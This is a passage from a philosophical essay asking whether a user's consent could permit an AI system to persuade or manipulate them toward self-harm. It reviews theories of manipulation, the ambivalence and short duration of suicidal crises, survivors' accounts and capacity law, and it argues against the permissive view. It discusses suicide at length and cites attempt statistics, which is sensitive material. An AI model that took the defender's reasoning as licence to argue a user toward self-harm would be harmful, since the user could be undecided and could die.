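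On one familiar view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fits hypnosis and the popular idea of subliminal advertising, but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, because people notice those and think about them. It makes sense on this view for a person to consent to manipulation if they have finished reasoning. A smoker who goes to a hypnotist has already concluded that he should quit and only needs help doing it. If a person is undecided, the manipulation would replace reasoning they still have to do.

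Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition makes consent puzzling, because users who knew exactly how a system was influencing them would not be manipulated, and users who didn't know would have agreed to something they could not inspect. People do sometimes agree to concealment in general terms, as when they buy tickets to a magic show. But Klenk rejects the definition because some manipulation is overt. In one of his examples, a Twitter user knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke an emotional reaction, but still feels more resentful after browsing. A user who asks for manipulation and watches it happen could be just as susceptible.

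Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. A user who tells a system to say whatever works is asking for this. Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, so he can allow that consent sometimes makes it acceptable. The smoker who asks for nagging loses little, because they already know why they want to quit. Someone who hasn't decided needs to see the reasons, and a persuader who doesn't care whether they do can't help them decide.

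Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing when algorithms select what people see online. This problem is less serious here because the user has stated the goal, and the system produces its arguments in pursuit of that goal whether or not it has intentions.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford entry, defends the Mistake Account of manipulation in a 2025 book. Trickery leads people into faulty states of mind, such as false beliefs or unwarranted emotions, while manipulative pressure leads them to act against their better judgment. On this account, manipulation is bad because the mistakes it causes are bad. Consent might remove people's grounds for complaining that someone led them into a mistake, but it cannot make a false belief true. If the smoker comes to believe that one more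 cigarette will be fatal, the mistake does little harm and helps them do what they think best. A mistaken belief that one's life cannot improve is just as dangerous to a person who asked to be persuaded as to one who did not.

Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators turn people's agency against itself. The victim still reasons, but the manipulator has arranged for that reasoning to serve the manipulator's ends. Renzo thinks this is true even of benevolent manipulation, because a friend who manipulates you toward your own goal still does not treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The alcoholic's request seems to avoid this objection, since the alcoholic chose both the goal and the help. But an undecided user has not adopted self-harm as a goal, so a system that argued for it would be supplying the goal. Even if the user's goal is to reach a decision, as a defender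 might say, a decision either way would achieve it, so that goal gives the system no reason to argue for self-harm in particular.

Sophie Gibert's theory helps the defender most. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she argues that manipulation is wrong only when and because it infringes some other right against interference. In her summary of the paper on the German website Soziopolis, she adds that these are not themselves rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. Parmer (2024) discusses one of her examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert suggests that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. People can waive that sort of right, so if Tom had asked Molly to mislead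 him, he would have little to complain about.

Parmer objects that Gibert introduces this right without a general theory of such rights, and argues that manipulation can still be wrong by default. On that view, a consideration can make manipulation permissible by outweighing the wrong or by cancelling it, and step 2 requires consent to cancel it. Parmer explains basketball players' trash talk by the conventions of competition, which produce goods that the players have in common. Nothing comparable would justify persuading someone toward self-harm. Even if Gibert is right and the user has waived every relevant right against interference, we still have to consider the harm.

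Sarah Buss, whose 2005 paper the Stanford entry discusses, doubts that the value of autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. Manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and depend on their doing so. Buss also argues that autonomous people would not rationally reject all manipulation, because some of it is benign and even valuable, as in courtship. Her examples are of harmless or rewarding manipulation, and she does not deny that manipulation is sometimes wrong, so her argument does not show that there is little wrong for consent to remove. If autonomy doesn't explain the wrong, it is less obvious that a user's autonomous agreement would remove it.

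### Harm, indecision and changing one's mind

Harm is a separate objection to manipulation. The Stanford entry says that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, but that harm plausibly makes it worse. Sunstein's alcoholic both consents to the manipulation and benefits from it, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to making it acceptable. Someone who asks to be persuaded toward self-harm also consents, but the manipulation would harm them.

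People can also consent to harm. Surgical patients and boxers do, but they have decided to accept an injury, or the risk of one, for the sake of something else, and the undecided user has made no such decision. Sunstein's argument from welfare also relied on the alcoholic's judgment that he would be better off sober. Someone unsure whether to self-harm has not judged that it would make them better off, so their request is poor evidence that persuasion would be good for them.

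A user might instead say that they decided long ago and that only a passing fear holds them back. They would be claiming to be like Ulysses, with fear in place of the Sirens' song. This differs from the original case, in which the person is undecided, although an undecided person might say the same thing.

The comparison with Ulysses still doesn't work. He knew before he sailed what the song would do to him, and that its power would fade once the ship had passed. It is much harder to know that a fear of dying is only a passing urge, because the fear may express the person's own wish to live. If Ulysses had been wrong about which of his desires would pass, he could have turned the ship round the next day. An arrangement modelled on his would keep the person alive until they could choose again.

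Consent to being manipulated is also hard to withdraw. Consent to an ongoing activity normally lasts only as long as the person keeps giving it, which is why a patient can tell a dentist to stop halfway through. Successful manipulation, however, changes how the person judges whether to object. A user who has accepted the system's conclusion may no longer want it to stop, but the influence itself has produced that willingness.

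Like manipulation, an ordinary argument can make people stop wanting to resist it. But people convinced by an argument can go back over the reasons later and may find a flaw. Manipulation can damage the judgment they would need to do this, and suicide takes away the chance to reconsider.

A defender can also point out that the user, unlike Ulysses, can close the conversation at any time. This is a good answer to many complaints about advertisements and sales talk, but it is weaker here because the user has to want to leave, and the persuader is trying to change what they want.

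Consent to being persuaded is also hard to withdraw in practice. An undecided user is likely to hesitate, and the system must then interpret a message such as "I'm not sure". If it treats the message as resistance to overcome, the user has no reliable way to withdraw. If it treats the message as a withdrawal, it has to stop almost immediately, because the user was unsure from the start. Agreeing on a special word for "stop" would make withdrawal clearer, but a user whom the system had already persuaded would not want to say it.

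Ulysses dealt with this difficulty by telling his crew in advance to ignore his pleas. This was sensible because ignoring them kept him alive. In other circumstances, doubt about consent is a reason to check. In Bromwich and Millum's example, someone asks a friend for a favour just as a loud train passes, and the friend nods politely. The person should ask again instead of relying on the nod. Bromwich and Millum think more extensive checks are justified when acting without valid consent would be a serious wrong.

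### Sound arguments for one side

A defender could avoid many of these objections by giving up manipulation. Suppose the system used no pressure or lies, only arguments with true premises and valid reasoning. This looks like rational persuasion, which doesn't need consent to excuse it.

But a speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. The system could truthfully tell the climber about the view from the summit, the good forecast and the people who called the climb the best day of their lives, and leave out how many parties have needed rescue.

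Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defines what he calls rational manipulation. The persuader argues for a conclusion they sincerely believe, but deliberately leaves out true evidence for fear that it would lead the listener to the opposite view. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. In Breakey's example, Anna tries to convince Bob of her pro-choice view of abortion but withholds facts about fetal development that she thinks would mislead him. She would not be manipulating him if she had merely put her best arguments first or run out of time.

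Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if her conclusion is correct, because Bob has not agreed to her strategy and she has used her own judgment where he was entitled to use his. Breakey considers this more worrying than a catchy jingle or an attractive model in an advertisement. People can step back from those and think more objectively. Stepping back would do little to help Bob, because Anna has interfered with the material he would be thinking about.

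A user who asks for a one-sided case knows that it is one-sided, so Breakey's objection to Anna does not directly apply. Breakey says that a charge of manipulation is harder to sustain if listeners know that the persuader will suppress evidence, because they can decide whether to engage and can look for information elsewhere. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson wants to sell. Anna's method also fails Breakey's "sunlight test" because it would not work if Bob understood what she was doing, whereas the user understands the method from the beginning.

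People can know that a speaker has left something out without knowing what it is. Jurors hear both sides before reaching a verdict, and a car buyer can visit another dealer, but someone who confides only in a chatbot, like the woman in NPR's report, may never hear the other side. They would have too few alternatives in the way Pettigrew describes on the Blog of the APA, even though they had asked for a one-sided case.

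Expectations can also be unclear. Breakey mentions a doctor who wants a patient to accept a treatment but also has to obtain informed consent, and a best friend who sells cars. An AI system that usually gives a user balanced advice is in a similar position when it argues one side on request. Over a long conversation, the user may lose track of which statements were advocacy and mistake them for the system's honest assessment.

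Anna at least believes what she is arguing for. A system that argues for whatever conclusion a user names need not believe it, and if it doesn't, it fails to meet another of Breakey's conditions for rational manipulation. But Breakey says explicitly that arguments outside his definition may also be wrong to make, perhaps for the same reasons.

The idea of a sound but one-sided case also has a logical problem. A magnificent view is a reason to make a climb, but it doesn't establish that the climber should go. To establish that, the system would also have to show that nothing outweighs the view, which it cannot honestly do without looking at the risks. Similarly, to make a sound argument for self-harm, the system would have to consider the person's reasons for living, the people who would be affected and the help that might relieve the person's distress. If it did so fairly, it would no longer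 be making the one-sided case that the user requested.

### The smoker, the climber and the person asking about self-harm

Consent does the most to justify manipulation when a smoker asks an AI system to manipulate them into quitting. They have already decided to quit, the manipulation supports that decision, and they can call it off without losing much. Nagging is no longer insulting once they have asked for it. Their consent still has limits, since asking for guilt trips does not permit the system to frighten their children.

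The climber has not decided, so manipulation would not be helping them keep a resolution they had already made. If the system talked them into the climb by playing on their shame, their request might remove the insult, but the decision would still be less their own. The objection to manipulating an undecided person therefore applies to the climber too. It doesn't apply to rational persuasion, so the system can give the climber real reasons to go, even enthusiastically, as long as it is honest about the danger. A one-sided pep talk may also be acceptable if the climber asked for one and has the route's accident record available.

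If the person asking about self-harm has given valid consent, they may have given up the right to complain that they were tricked or pressured without permission. But they had made no earlier resolution to harm themselves, so a decision that the system produced through trickery or pressure would not be a voluntary choice that others had to respect. It might also be too late by the time they wanted to withdraw their consent. The argument needs Step 2 to be true of this person, not just roughly true of the smoker.

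## Whose will the request expresses

Step 3 of the argument is that the user has asked. But someone who asks to be persuaded to self-harm has not decided to do it. The request shows that they want persuasion, and people can want that for very different reasons.

### Three readings of the request

The person may have a settled wish to harm themselves but be unable to bring themselves to act on it. They would then be asking for help overcoming their hesitation, as someone who has decided to resign might ask a friend to talk them into sending the letter.

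The user may also be undecided. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) describes this ambivalence as exhausting and stressful in itself. A person in that state might ask to be persuaded because they want the inner conflict to end, whatever the outcome.

The request may be a way of asking for help. Someone can say "convince me" hoping that the other person will refuse, argue back or show that they care.

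If the user has a settled wish to self-harm, persuasion would help carry it out. If they are undecided, it would take the decision away from them. If they hoped to be contradicted, it would give them the opposite of what they wanted, perhaps the only time they asked anyone.

The same request can express a settled wish, indecision or a bid for help, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart. A settled wish should last through changes of mood and circumstance, and the person should still hold it after hearing the case against it. An undecided person is more likely to consider reasons for living. Teismann and colleagues note that some people never state their ambivalence but reveal it through words such as "maybe" and "not now". Someone seeking help may answer readily when asked what has happened or what they would want if the pain eased. None of these signs is reliable alone, and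 a person can move from one state to another within an evening.

People in distress often describe something close to a bid for help. In *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, many young people texting a helpline wrote that they did not want to be dead but wanted their pain to end or their problems solved. Because they had already contacted a helpline, they were probably more open to help than most people in distress. Even a suicide attempt does not prove that a person wishes to die. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had recently survived an attempt. One man said that he had not wanted to die and had meant to frighten his wife.

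### The wish to live and the wish to die

In 1977 the psychologist Maria Kovacs and the psychiatrist Aaron Beck measured the wish to live and the wish to die separately, instead of treating suicidal feeling as a single scale, in patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had shown more serious intent during the attempt.

Their patients had all survived, so the study could not show whether the balance of the two wishes predicts death. Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live*, tested this with 5,814 psychiatric outpatients in Philadelphia. Clinicians rated each wish from zero to two at a first interview, and the researchers followed death records for a median of ten years. Forty-four patients died by suicide. The rate was about 6.5 times higher among patients with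 a moderate to strong wish to die and no wish to live than among the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.6, and most of the patients were educated white Americans. Because suicide was so rare in the group, the score is also a poor guide to whether any one patient will die by suicide.

Even a weak wish to live seems to matter, because the risk of suicide was highest among patients in whom clinicians found none. But the patients who died by suicide did so about four years after the interview on average, and a rating that captured only a passing mood would be unlikely to predict deaths so much later. Some people do have a lasting inclination toward death, and defenders of the settled-wish reading can fairly cite them.

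Most suicidal people, however, report both a wish to live and a wish to die. Teismann and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of suicidal people said they had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die, and another study in which half of those who had attempted suicide were still ambivalent during the attempt. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a sample of 888 people in which 85.4% of those who had made an attempt had been ambivalent about dying. The figures differ partly because the studies asked about different moments. Teismann and colleagues say there is little high-quality research on the subject. They also cite a study in which 17% of people who had made an attempt reported no earlier suicidal thoughts or plans.

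In the Iranian interviews, 13 of the 15 people described ambivalence beforehand, and 12 described a sudden decision. One woman said that when she decided, her doubts were "not resolved, just … silenced". The sample is tiny, and the researchers, who included Teismann, were looking for the stages that his model predicts. Still, her account suggests that a person can stop hesitating without having made up their mind. A system that talked a user out of their doubts could produce the same silence and treat it as a decision.

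### How long a suicidal crisis lasts

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first suicidal thought of that episode and the attempt. 74.4% said that ten minutes or less had passed between deciding and acting.

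Other studies also found short intervals, though not always that short. Harvard School of Public Health's *When?* summarizes a study of people who had nearly died in an attempt, in which 24% had acted within five minutes of deciding and another 47% within an hour. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues studied an Indian sample in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*. The whole process lasted a median of 30 minutes, but more than two hours for almost a quarter of the people.

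All of these people were looking back, and those in Innsbruck may have played down or exaggerated what had happened. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, avoided much of this problem by surveying people as they went about their lives. Over 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts gave 20,255 responses to short phone surveys, sometimes every ten minutes, rating their desire and their intent to kill themselves "right now" from zero to ten. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's intent predicted their later intent for only two or three hours, while their desire predicted their later desire for about 20 hours.

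The next morning, a person who made the request late at night may still have some wish to die, but their readiness to act on it may well have passed.

The wish itself can last for months, and short episodes can recur for years. The typical participant in the phone study had experienced suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days of their life, the equivalent of five years. That study did not measure suicidal behaviour. In Innsbruck, patients whose crisis lasted longer than ten minutes showed higher suicidal intent, and a student quoted in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* described attempts that followed months of build-up. A persuader could easily mistake someone who has felt this way for years for someone in a crisis that would have passed in an hour, or the reverse.

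### What people say afterwards

The best-known evidence on what happens after someone prevents a suicide attempt comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Richard Seiden. Of 515 people who were stopped at a single site in the United States over more than three decades, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the idea that a person who is stopped once will find another way. But Seiden counted deaths, which can't show whether the survivors were glad to have been stopped, and the people who were stopped may have been more hesitant than those who died.

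Survivors' own accounts are more mixed. According to Teismann and colleagues, about 35% of people who have survived an attempt say they are glad, 36% to 43% are ambivalent, and 14% to 22% regret surviving. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (2005) reports that, among 393 survivors followed for five to ten years, those who wished they had died were 2.5 times as likely as the others to die by suicide later.

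Cliffe, Katsampa and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt*, interviewed people in Britain whose suicide attempts someone had interrupted. One person was angry when a friend happened to phone, but not after they had talked. Others were still distressed that someone had stopped them, especially if they had been met with force or contempt. Of the 39 people invited, 21 agreed to take part. The researchers did not invite anyone who had been suicidal in the previous month, which probably made the group more favourable to having been stopped.

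Every interview study leaves out people who died, many of them on a first attempt, so researchers could never have interviewed those people as survivors. People who died may have had more settled wishes than those who lived. The Philadelphia study is valuable partly because clinicians rated patients before anyone knew who would die, though it covers only people who had come to a psychiatric clinic.

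A large minority of survivors are glad to have survived and a smaller group are not, so nobody can tell a particular user that they will certainly be grateful later. But the evidence is clear enough to treat a request for persuasion, on its own, as a weak sign of a settled wish.

### Ranking a person's conflicting wishes

If someone wants both to live and to die, anyone who claims that the request expresses that person's will needs a reason why the wish to die should count for more than the wish to live.

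One way to rank a person's conflicting wishes is by time. We usually follow the latest instruction, since people are entitled to change their minds. But under that rule, an AI system that persuades a user at half past twelve would be following a request the user made at midnight and would have regretted by one o'clock. We could instead favour the wish the person has held longest. For most people in the phone study this would favour staying alive, because 74% of them most often rated their intent at zero and 56% most often rated their desire at zero. But the same rule would give the opposite answer for someone who had wanted to die every day for years. Lasting wishes are also not always better ones, since someone who leaves a bad marriage after twenty years of wanting to stay may be seeing it clearly for the first time.

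We might also count the wishes of the person's future self. People ordinarily care about their future and plan for it, and the undecided user probably does too, or little would hold them back. A defender can correctly reply that no future self will exist to complain if the person dies, but the user's concern for their future exists now. What the future self would want is uncertain, as the survivors' answers show. This uncertainty is a reason to leave the decision open, because only a person who lives can later disagree with the advice they were given.

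In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different way to rank desires. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of those desires should move them to act. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. For Frankfurt, this higher desire reflects the addict's own will, and the craving acts on him almost like an outside force.

Frankfurt's theory is the best account for the defender, because a request for persuasion looks like a higher-order desire: the user wants to want something more than they now do. The theory also fits how some people describe suicidal thoughts. In the online posts studied in *I don't wanna die, but my brain insists that I should*, some writers experienced the thoughts as intrusions against their will, while others firmly said that the wish was their own. The theory would rightly treat these two groups differently.

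A person can want to feel a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. Similarly, a user might want to find out whether any argument could move them, and be relieved if none did. Frankfurt's later work raises a more serious difficulty. He came to think that a person identifies with a desire only if they are wholehearted, meaning that they are not divided about which of their desires they want to prevail. An ambivalent user may want their wish to die to prevail and, a moment later, want it to lose. On Frankfurt's account, that person does not yet have a settled will for anyone to carry out.

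Critics of Frankfurt also ask why a higher-order desire should have special authority, since it is only another desire. Distress could easily shape desires at both levels. A person who wants to die because of temporary despair may endorse that wish because of the same despair.

### Whether the wish is the person's own

Some philosophers instead ask whether a desire is authentic, meaning that it belongs to who the person really is. Anorexia is the usual test case. In interviews by the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, the ethicist Tony Hope and colleagues, some people with anorexia described the illness as separate from their real self, while others saw it as part of who they were. Overriding a patient's wish to refuse food might restore her own will if the wish comes from an illness she regards as alien, but that justification is much harder to give if she regards the illness as part of herself.

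The same dispute arises over depression. A wish to die that comes and goes with a depressive episode looks like a symptom, and the recovered person may hardly recognize it. (The next section covers how depression affects decisional capacity.) But some people have been depressed for most of their adult lives and have no earlier self to compare with. It would be strange to tell a fifty-year-old woman in this position that her real self is someone she has never been.

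Calling a wish inauthentic can also hide a value judgment. When an antidepressant lifts someone's mood and they want to live, hardly anyone calls the new wish inauthentic because a drug produced it. We also rarely call sudden love or religious conversion inauthentic unless we disapprove of the partner or the sect. If we discount a wish to die because illness produced it but accept a wish to live that medication produced, our real reason may be that we think life is better. That may be a good reason, but we should give it openly rather than present it as a discovery about the person's true self.

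Authenticity can still be useful if the person judges it themselves. A listener can ask the person whether the wish feels like their own, whether they have felt otherwise, and what they cared about then. The answers are evidence even without a theory of the true self. The listener should also be prepared to hear that the wish does feel like the person's own.

The same wish could come first in all of these rankings. Someone might have wanted to die for years, endorse that wish wholeheartedly and recognize it as their own. They would have a much stronger claim to have their decision respected, but they would also have little need of persuasion. If fear holds them back, Teismann and colleagues would count that fear as one side of the ambivalence, which again makes it doubtful that they endorse the wish wholeheartedly.

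### Agreement that persuasion produces

A defender might concede that the user has no settled will at the start but argue that they will have one by the end. If the system persuades them, they will agree, and perhaps their agreement can justify the persuasion that produced it.

In an essay on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew explains why the way a preference forms can matter even when the preference is genuine. Suppose a bullying family punished you whenever you wanted anything for yourself, and you became someone who always gives things away. You sincerely offer a visitor an ornament. Pettigrew thinks it would still be wrong for the visitor to take it, though less wrong than if you had not offered.

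According to Pettigrew, some influences leave people little room to form their own preferences, and others leave them the room but not the resources to do so. Constant pressure toward self-harm would leave a user little room, and a one-sided case for it would leave them without the resources. Unlike the people in Pettigrew's examples, the user asked for the influence, but it still affects their preference in the same way, just as a sedative makes people drowsy even when they asked for it.

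In Pettigrew's essay, a partner and society press Holt into parenthood, and Holt can later fully consent to a second child. Pettigrew does not claim that this consent redeems the earlier pressure, though a defender might cite the case as proof that it does. The consent covers only the second child, and the partner's treatment of Holt before the first remains unjust. Holt also learned what parenthood was like by living it, and could have gone on disliking it. Nobody can learn what being dead is like in this way and then report back, so a person whom a system persuades toward suicide has only the system's description to go on.

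The defender can draw a more promising argument from research ethics. Amulya Mandava and Joseph Millum argued in 2013 that researchers who manipulate people into joining a study always show some disrespect for their autonomy, but that only deceptive manipulation invalidates the consent. If a researcher plays on someone's guilt without misleading them, the person still knows what they are agreeing to. By the same reasoning, a user whom a system has openly pressured could still give valid consent.

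The argument may well be right about research, where consent permits researchers to do something, such as take blood. A user who agrees to harm themselves has decided what they will do, and that decision doesn't permit the system to do anything it hasn't already done. A theory of valid consent therefore can't establish that the decision was voluntary enough to deserve deference, or that the system was right to cause it. Before a study recruits anyone, an ethics committee also limits how much harm the study may do. Mandava and Millum could treat some pressure as tolerable partly because of such limits, and no similar limit applies to a conversation whose stated aim is injury.

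Even deception is sometimes acceptable in research if people agree to it beforehand. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* defends "authorized deception", in which a consent form warns volunteers that some of what they hear will be misleading. A user who says "lie to me if you have to" has arguably given the same kind of consent. But researchers normally explain the deception once the study is over, so that volunteers leave with true beliefs. A system that explained its deception before the user acted would undo its own persuasion, and it could not explain it to the user after a suicide.

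The user's eventual agreement also cannot justify the persuasion that produced it, because it would show only that the persuasion worked. If such agreement were a justification, any manipulation would be permissible as long as it succeeded, and the most skilful manipulators would be the least blameworthy.

If a persuaded person's agreement does not justify the persuasion, a rescued person's thanks do not automatically justify the rescue either, particularly if months of treatment encouraged them to feel grateful. The case for intervening has to rest on what people knew at the time, which was that the person might well be undecided and that waiting would leave both choices open. Some of the survivors whom Cliffe and colleagues interviewed never expressed thanks for being rescued.

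## What decisional capacity is, and how suicidal thinking affects it

Step 4 of the argument is that the user has capacity. This differs from step 3 because a person's wish can be lasting and recognizably their own while illness leaves them unable to decide whether to act on it. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. Capacity also applies outside medicine, for example to making a will.

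Capacity is specific to a particular decision and time. A man with dementia may be able to choose what to eat but not how to invest his savings, and a woman who is delirious on Monday may be able to make her own decisions by Thursday. Likewise, a user may be able to decide to ask for persuasion without being able to decide whether to harm themselves.

The abilities that make up decisional capacity come in degrees, but a judgment about capacity has to be yes or no, because either the person's decision stands or someone else decides. How well a person understands something is a matter of fact, as den Hartogh argues in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015), but whether they understand it well enough for their choice to stand is a value judgment. If we required perfect understanding, hardly anyone would have the capacity to decide anything.

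### The four abilities

The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed an influential model in which capacity consists of four abilities. A serious lack of any one may be enough for a finding of incapacity. Suppose a doctor has offered medication and weekly therapy to several patients with depression.

Understanding is the ability to take in the relevant information. Suppose a doctor asks two patients what their antidepressant does. One explains in her own words that it often lifts depression, takes some weeks to work and can have side effects. The other says it is a sleeping pill, even after the doctor has explained it twice.

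Appreciation is the ability to see that facts one understands apply to oneself. To assess it, a doctor asks whether the treatment might help this patient. One man says it might, but he would rather wait because his last course left him feeling dull. Another says it helps most people but cannot help him, and nothing makes him less certain, not even his good recovery from an earlier episode.

Reasoning is the ability to weigh the information and connect it to a choice. To assess it, the doctor asks how the patient reached her decision. One patient says she would rather put up with her symptoms than risk side effects during her exams. Another says she most wants to get back to work and agrees that treatment gives her the best chance of doing so, but she refuses it and can't say why.

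Expressing a choice means communicating a clear and reasonably consistent decision. A patient who declines treatment and gives the same answer the next morning has done this. Another patient, who accepts, refuses and accepts again within a few minutes, cannot settle on an answer, which is different from needing time to decide. A user who asks to be talked into self-harm may be able to express a choice but not have made one.

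Suicidal thinking seems most likely to affect appreciation. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) write in *Suicide risk assessment* that, for a suicidal person, appreciation includes recognizing what the crisis and their own decisions mean for their safety and well-being. Someone might know that suicidal crises often pass but be unable to believe that this one could.

Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, reviewed 17 publications, several of which try to explain how depression affects decision-making capacity. Sullivan and Youngner wrote that helplessness makes people underestimate what they could do about a serious illness, and that hopelessness can leave them unable to imagine their lives improving. Halpern described patients whose emotions make them so certain about the future that evidence no longer affects their beliefs.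 These patients may appear to deliberate without really considering any alternative.

Elliott described a different problem, in which severely depressed people appreciate a risk but don't care about it. He thought that people with so little concern for themselves could not be accountable for their decisions. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this differs from low self-esteem, which is common and does not automatically take away capacity.

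People who aren't ill can also have poor appreciation. A climber might recite a route's accident record and still feel sure that accidents happen only to other people.

### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses a similar test. People lack capacity for a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. The inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary, so a climber who is merely overconfident still has capacity. The Act doesn't mention appreciation, but the ability to "use or weigh" information partly overlaps with it. An English court considered that ability when it judged whether a depressed woman could make decisions about a lawsuit.

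*Risk of suicide is insufficient warrant for coercive treatment for mental illness* (Callaghan, Ryan and Kerridge, 2013) calls such tests functional because they assess what a person can do. An outcome test is based on whether the decision departs from social norms. A status test treats everyone in some group as lacking capacity, as the law does with young children. Under the Act, an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity, which rules out a pure outcome test. The Act also presumes that adults have capacity unless someone establishes otherwise.

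The presumption of capacity only tells people what to assume before they have a reason to check. This limits how far it can help a defender of the five-step argument, who might rely on both protections to say that we must presume the user has capacity and that self-harm is at worst an unwise decision. *Capacity and Suicide*, a legal analysis from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, says that the presumption is no substitute for an assessment when there is proper reason for doubt. It recommends an assessment by default once someone has taken even a partial step toward acting on suicidal intent, though it does not treat every statement of that intent as a proper reason for doubt. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had violated a man's right to life because doctors took his refusals of life-saving treatment at face value although he showed symptoms of mental disorder.

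English courts accept that a person can have the capacity to end their own life. In a 2015 case, a judge held that a woman known as C, who needed dialysis after a suicide attempt, had capacity to refuse it. Her daughters had testified that the refusal came from her values and personality. The court had time to hear from psychiatrists and family, but emergency departments usually do not. Mental Capacity Law and Policy says that when professionals have little information and delay could be fatal, they need less evidence to conclude that someone lacks capacity, but they must be willing to reconsider as they learn more.

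A psychiatrist who commented on that analysis asked what it would mean to weigh suicidal intent satisfactorily. Taking into account that death is irreversible can't be enough, since almost everyone would do that. The Act contains no standard for this, which is a gap in the test.

The presumption of capacity can also do harm. An independent review of England's mental health law heard from people who had sought help in distress and been told that nothing could be done, because they had capacity and it was their choice. The review suggested that overstretched staff may sometimes have said this because they had little else to offer. Capacity supports a person's right to refuse help, but these people had asked for it, so their capacity was no reason to withhold it.

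### Whether greater risk requires greater capacity

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in the 1980s for a risk-sensitive standard, under which a person needs more ability to make a decision as the possible harm grows. A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics would need little, while a patient deciding whether to stop life-sustaining treatment would need much more. An English judge stated the rule this way: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary as the harm grows for a similar reason, which is that failing to protect someone who was unable to decide is worse when the harm is graver.

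Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on this question and found that 22 supported a threshold that rises with risk. Many of the critics objected that the same patient could then have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose a doctor recommends a safe operation without which the patient will die. Agreeing carries little risk and refusing carries a great deal, so refusing would require more capacity. It is hard to see how an ability to decide could depend on which option the patient chooses. If patients have capacity only when they agree with their doctor, the doctor is making the decision.

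Buchanan and Brock accepted this consequence. Brock later argued that agreeing and refusing involve different reasoning, so a person might be capable of one but not the other. This is plausible in some cases, since a patient might accept an operation on good advice or refuse it because of a delusion about the surgeon. But this difference doesn't explain why risk as such should change how much ability a person needs.

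A better reply is that when the risk is greater, others need more evidence of the patient's capacity. Twelve of the publications in the review took only this view. A bank asks for more proof of identity before a large transfer than before a small one, although the customer's identity doesn't change. Similarly, a doctor may need only a short conversation before acting on a patient's agreement, but several interviews before accepting a refusal that will probably be fatal. The patient's ability is the same in both cases, but the doctor has to be surer of it when the patient refuses.

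The difference between the two versions is easier to see over time. If the doctor only lacks evidence, another interview or a talk with the family can supply it, and a patient whose capacity seemed doubtful on Monday may turn out to have had it all along. If the threshold has risen, more evidence won't help a patient whose abilities fall below it. Some philosophers doubt that the versions differ in practice, since a patient who can't produce enough evidence may be overridden either way.

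Den Hartogh resolves the oddity differently. He argues that what matters is the ability to choose between the options, so a patient who cannot validly refuse an operation cannot validly accept it either. We rarely notice this because doctors seldom examine the capacity of patients who agree with them. A choice that includes a very dangerous option may still require more ability, whichever option the person prefers. Even so, Den Hartogh thinks a variable standard conceals paternalism. He would prefer people to say openly that they are weighing a person's abilities against the harm, the person's own values and the drawbacks of overruling them.

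Both versions of the standard appear in practice. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, interviewed 26 liaison psychiatrists, who work with patients in general hospitals, about 73 hard cases in England, Scotland and New Zealand. In one case, an assessor had judged that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A therapist then found that her risk of choking was lower than staff had thought, and the psychiatrist concluded that she had capacity. Staff had also made mealtimes more flexible, but the psychiatrist thought the change in risk was significant. Other psychiatrists disliked raising the threshold and said they would only want more evidence. Some worried that either practice forces patients to prove their capacity, when the law presumes it.

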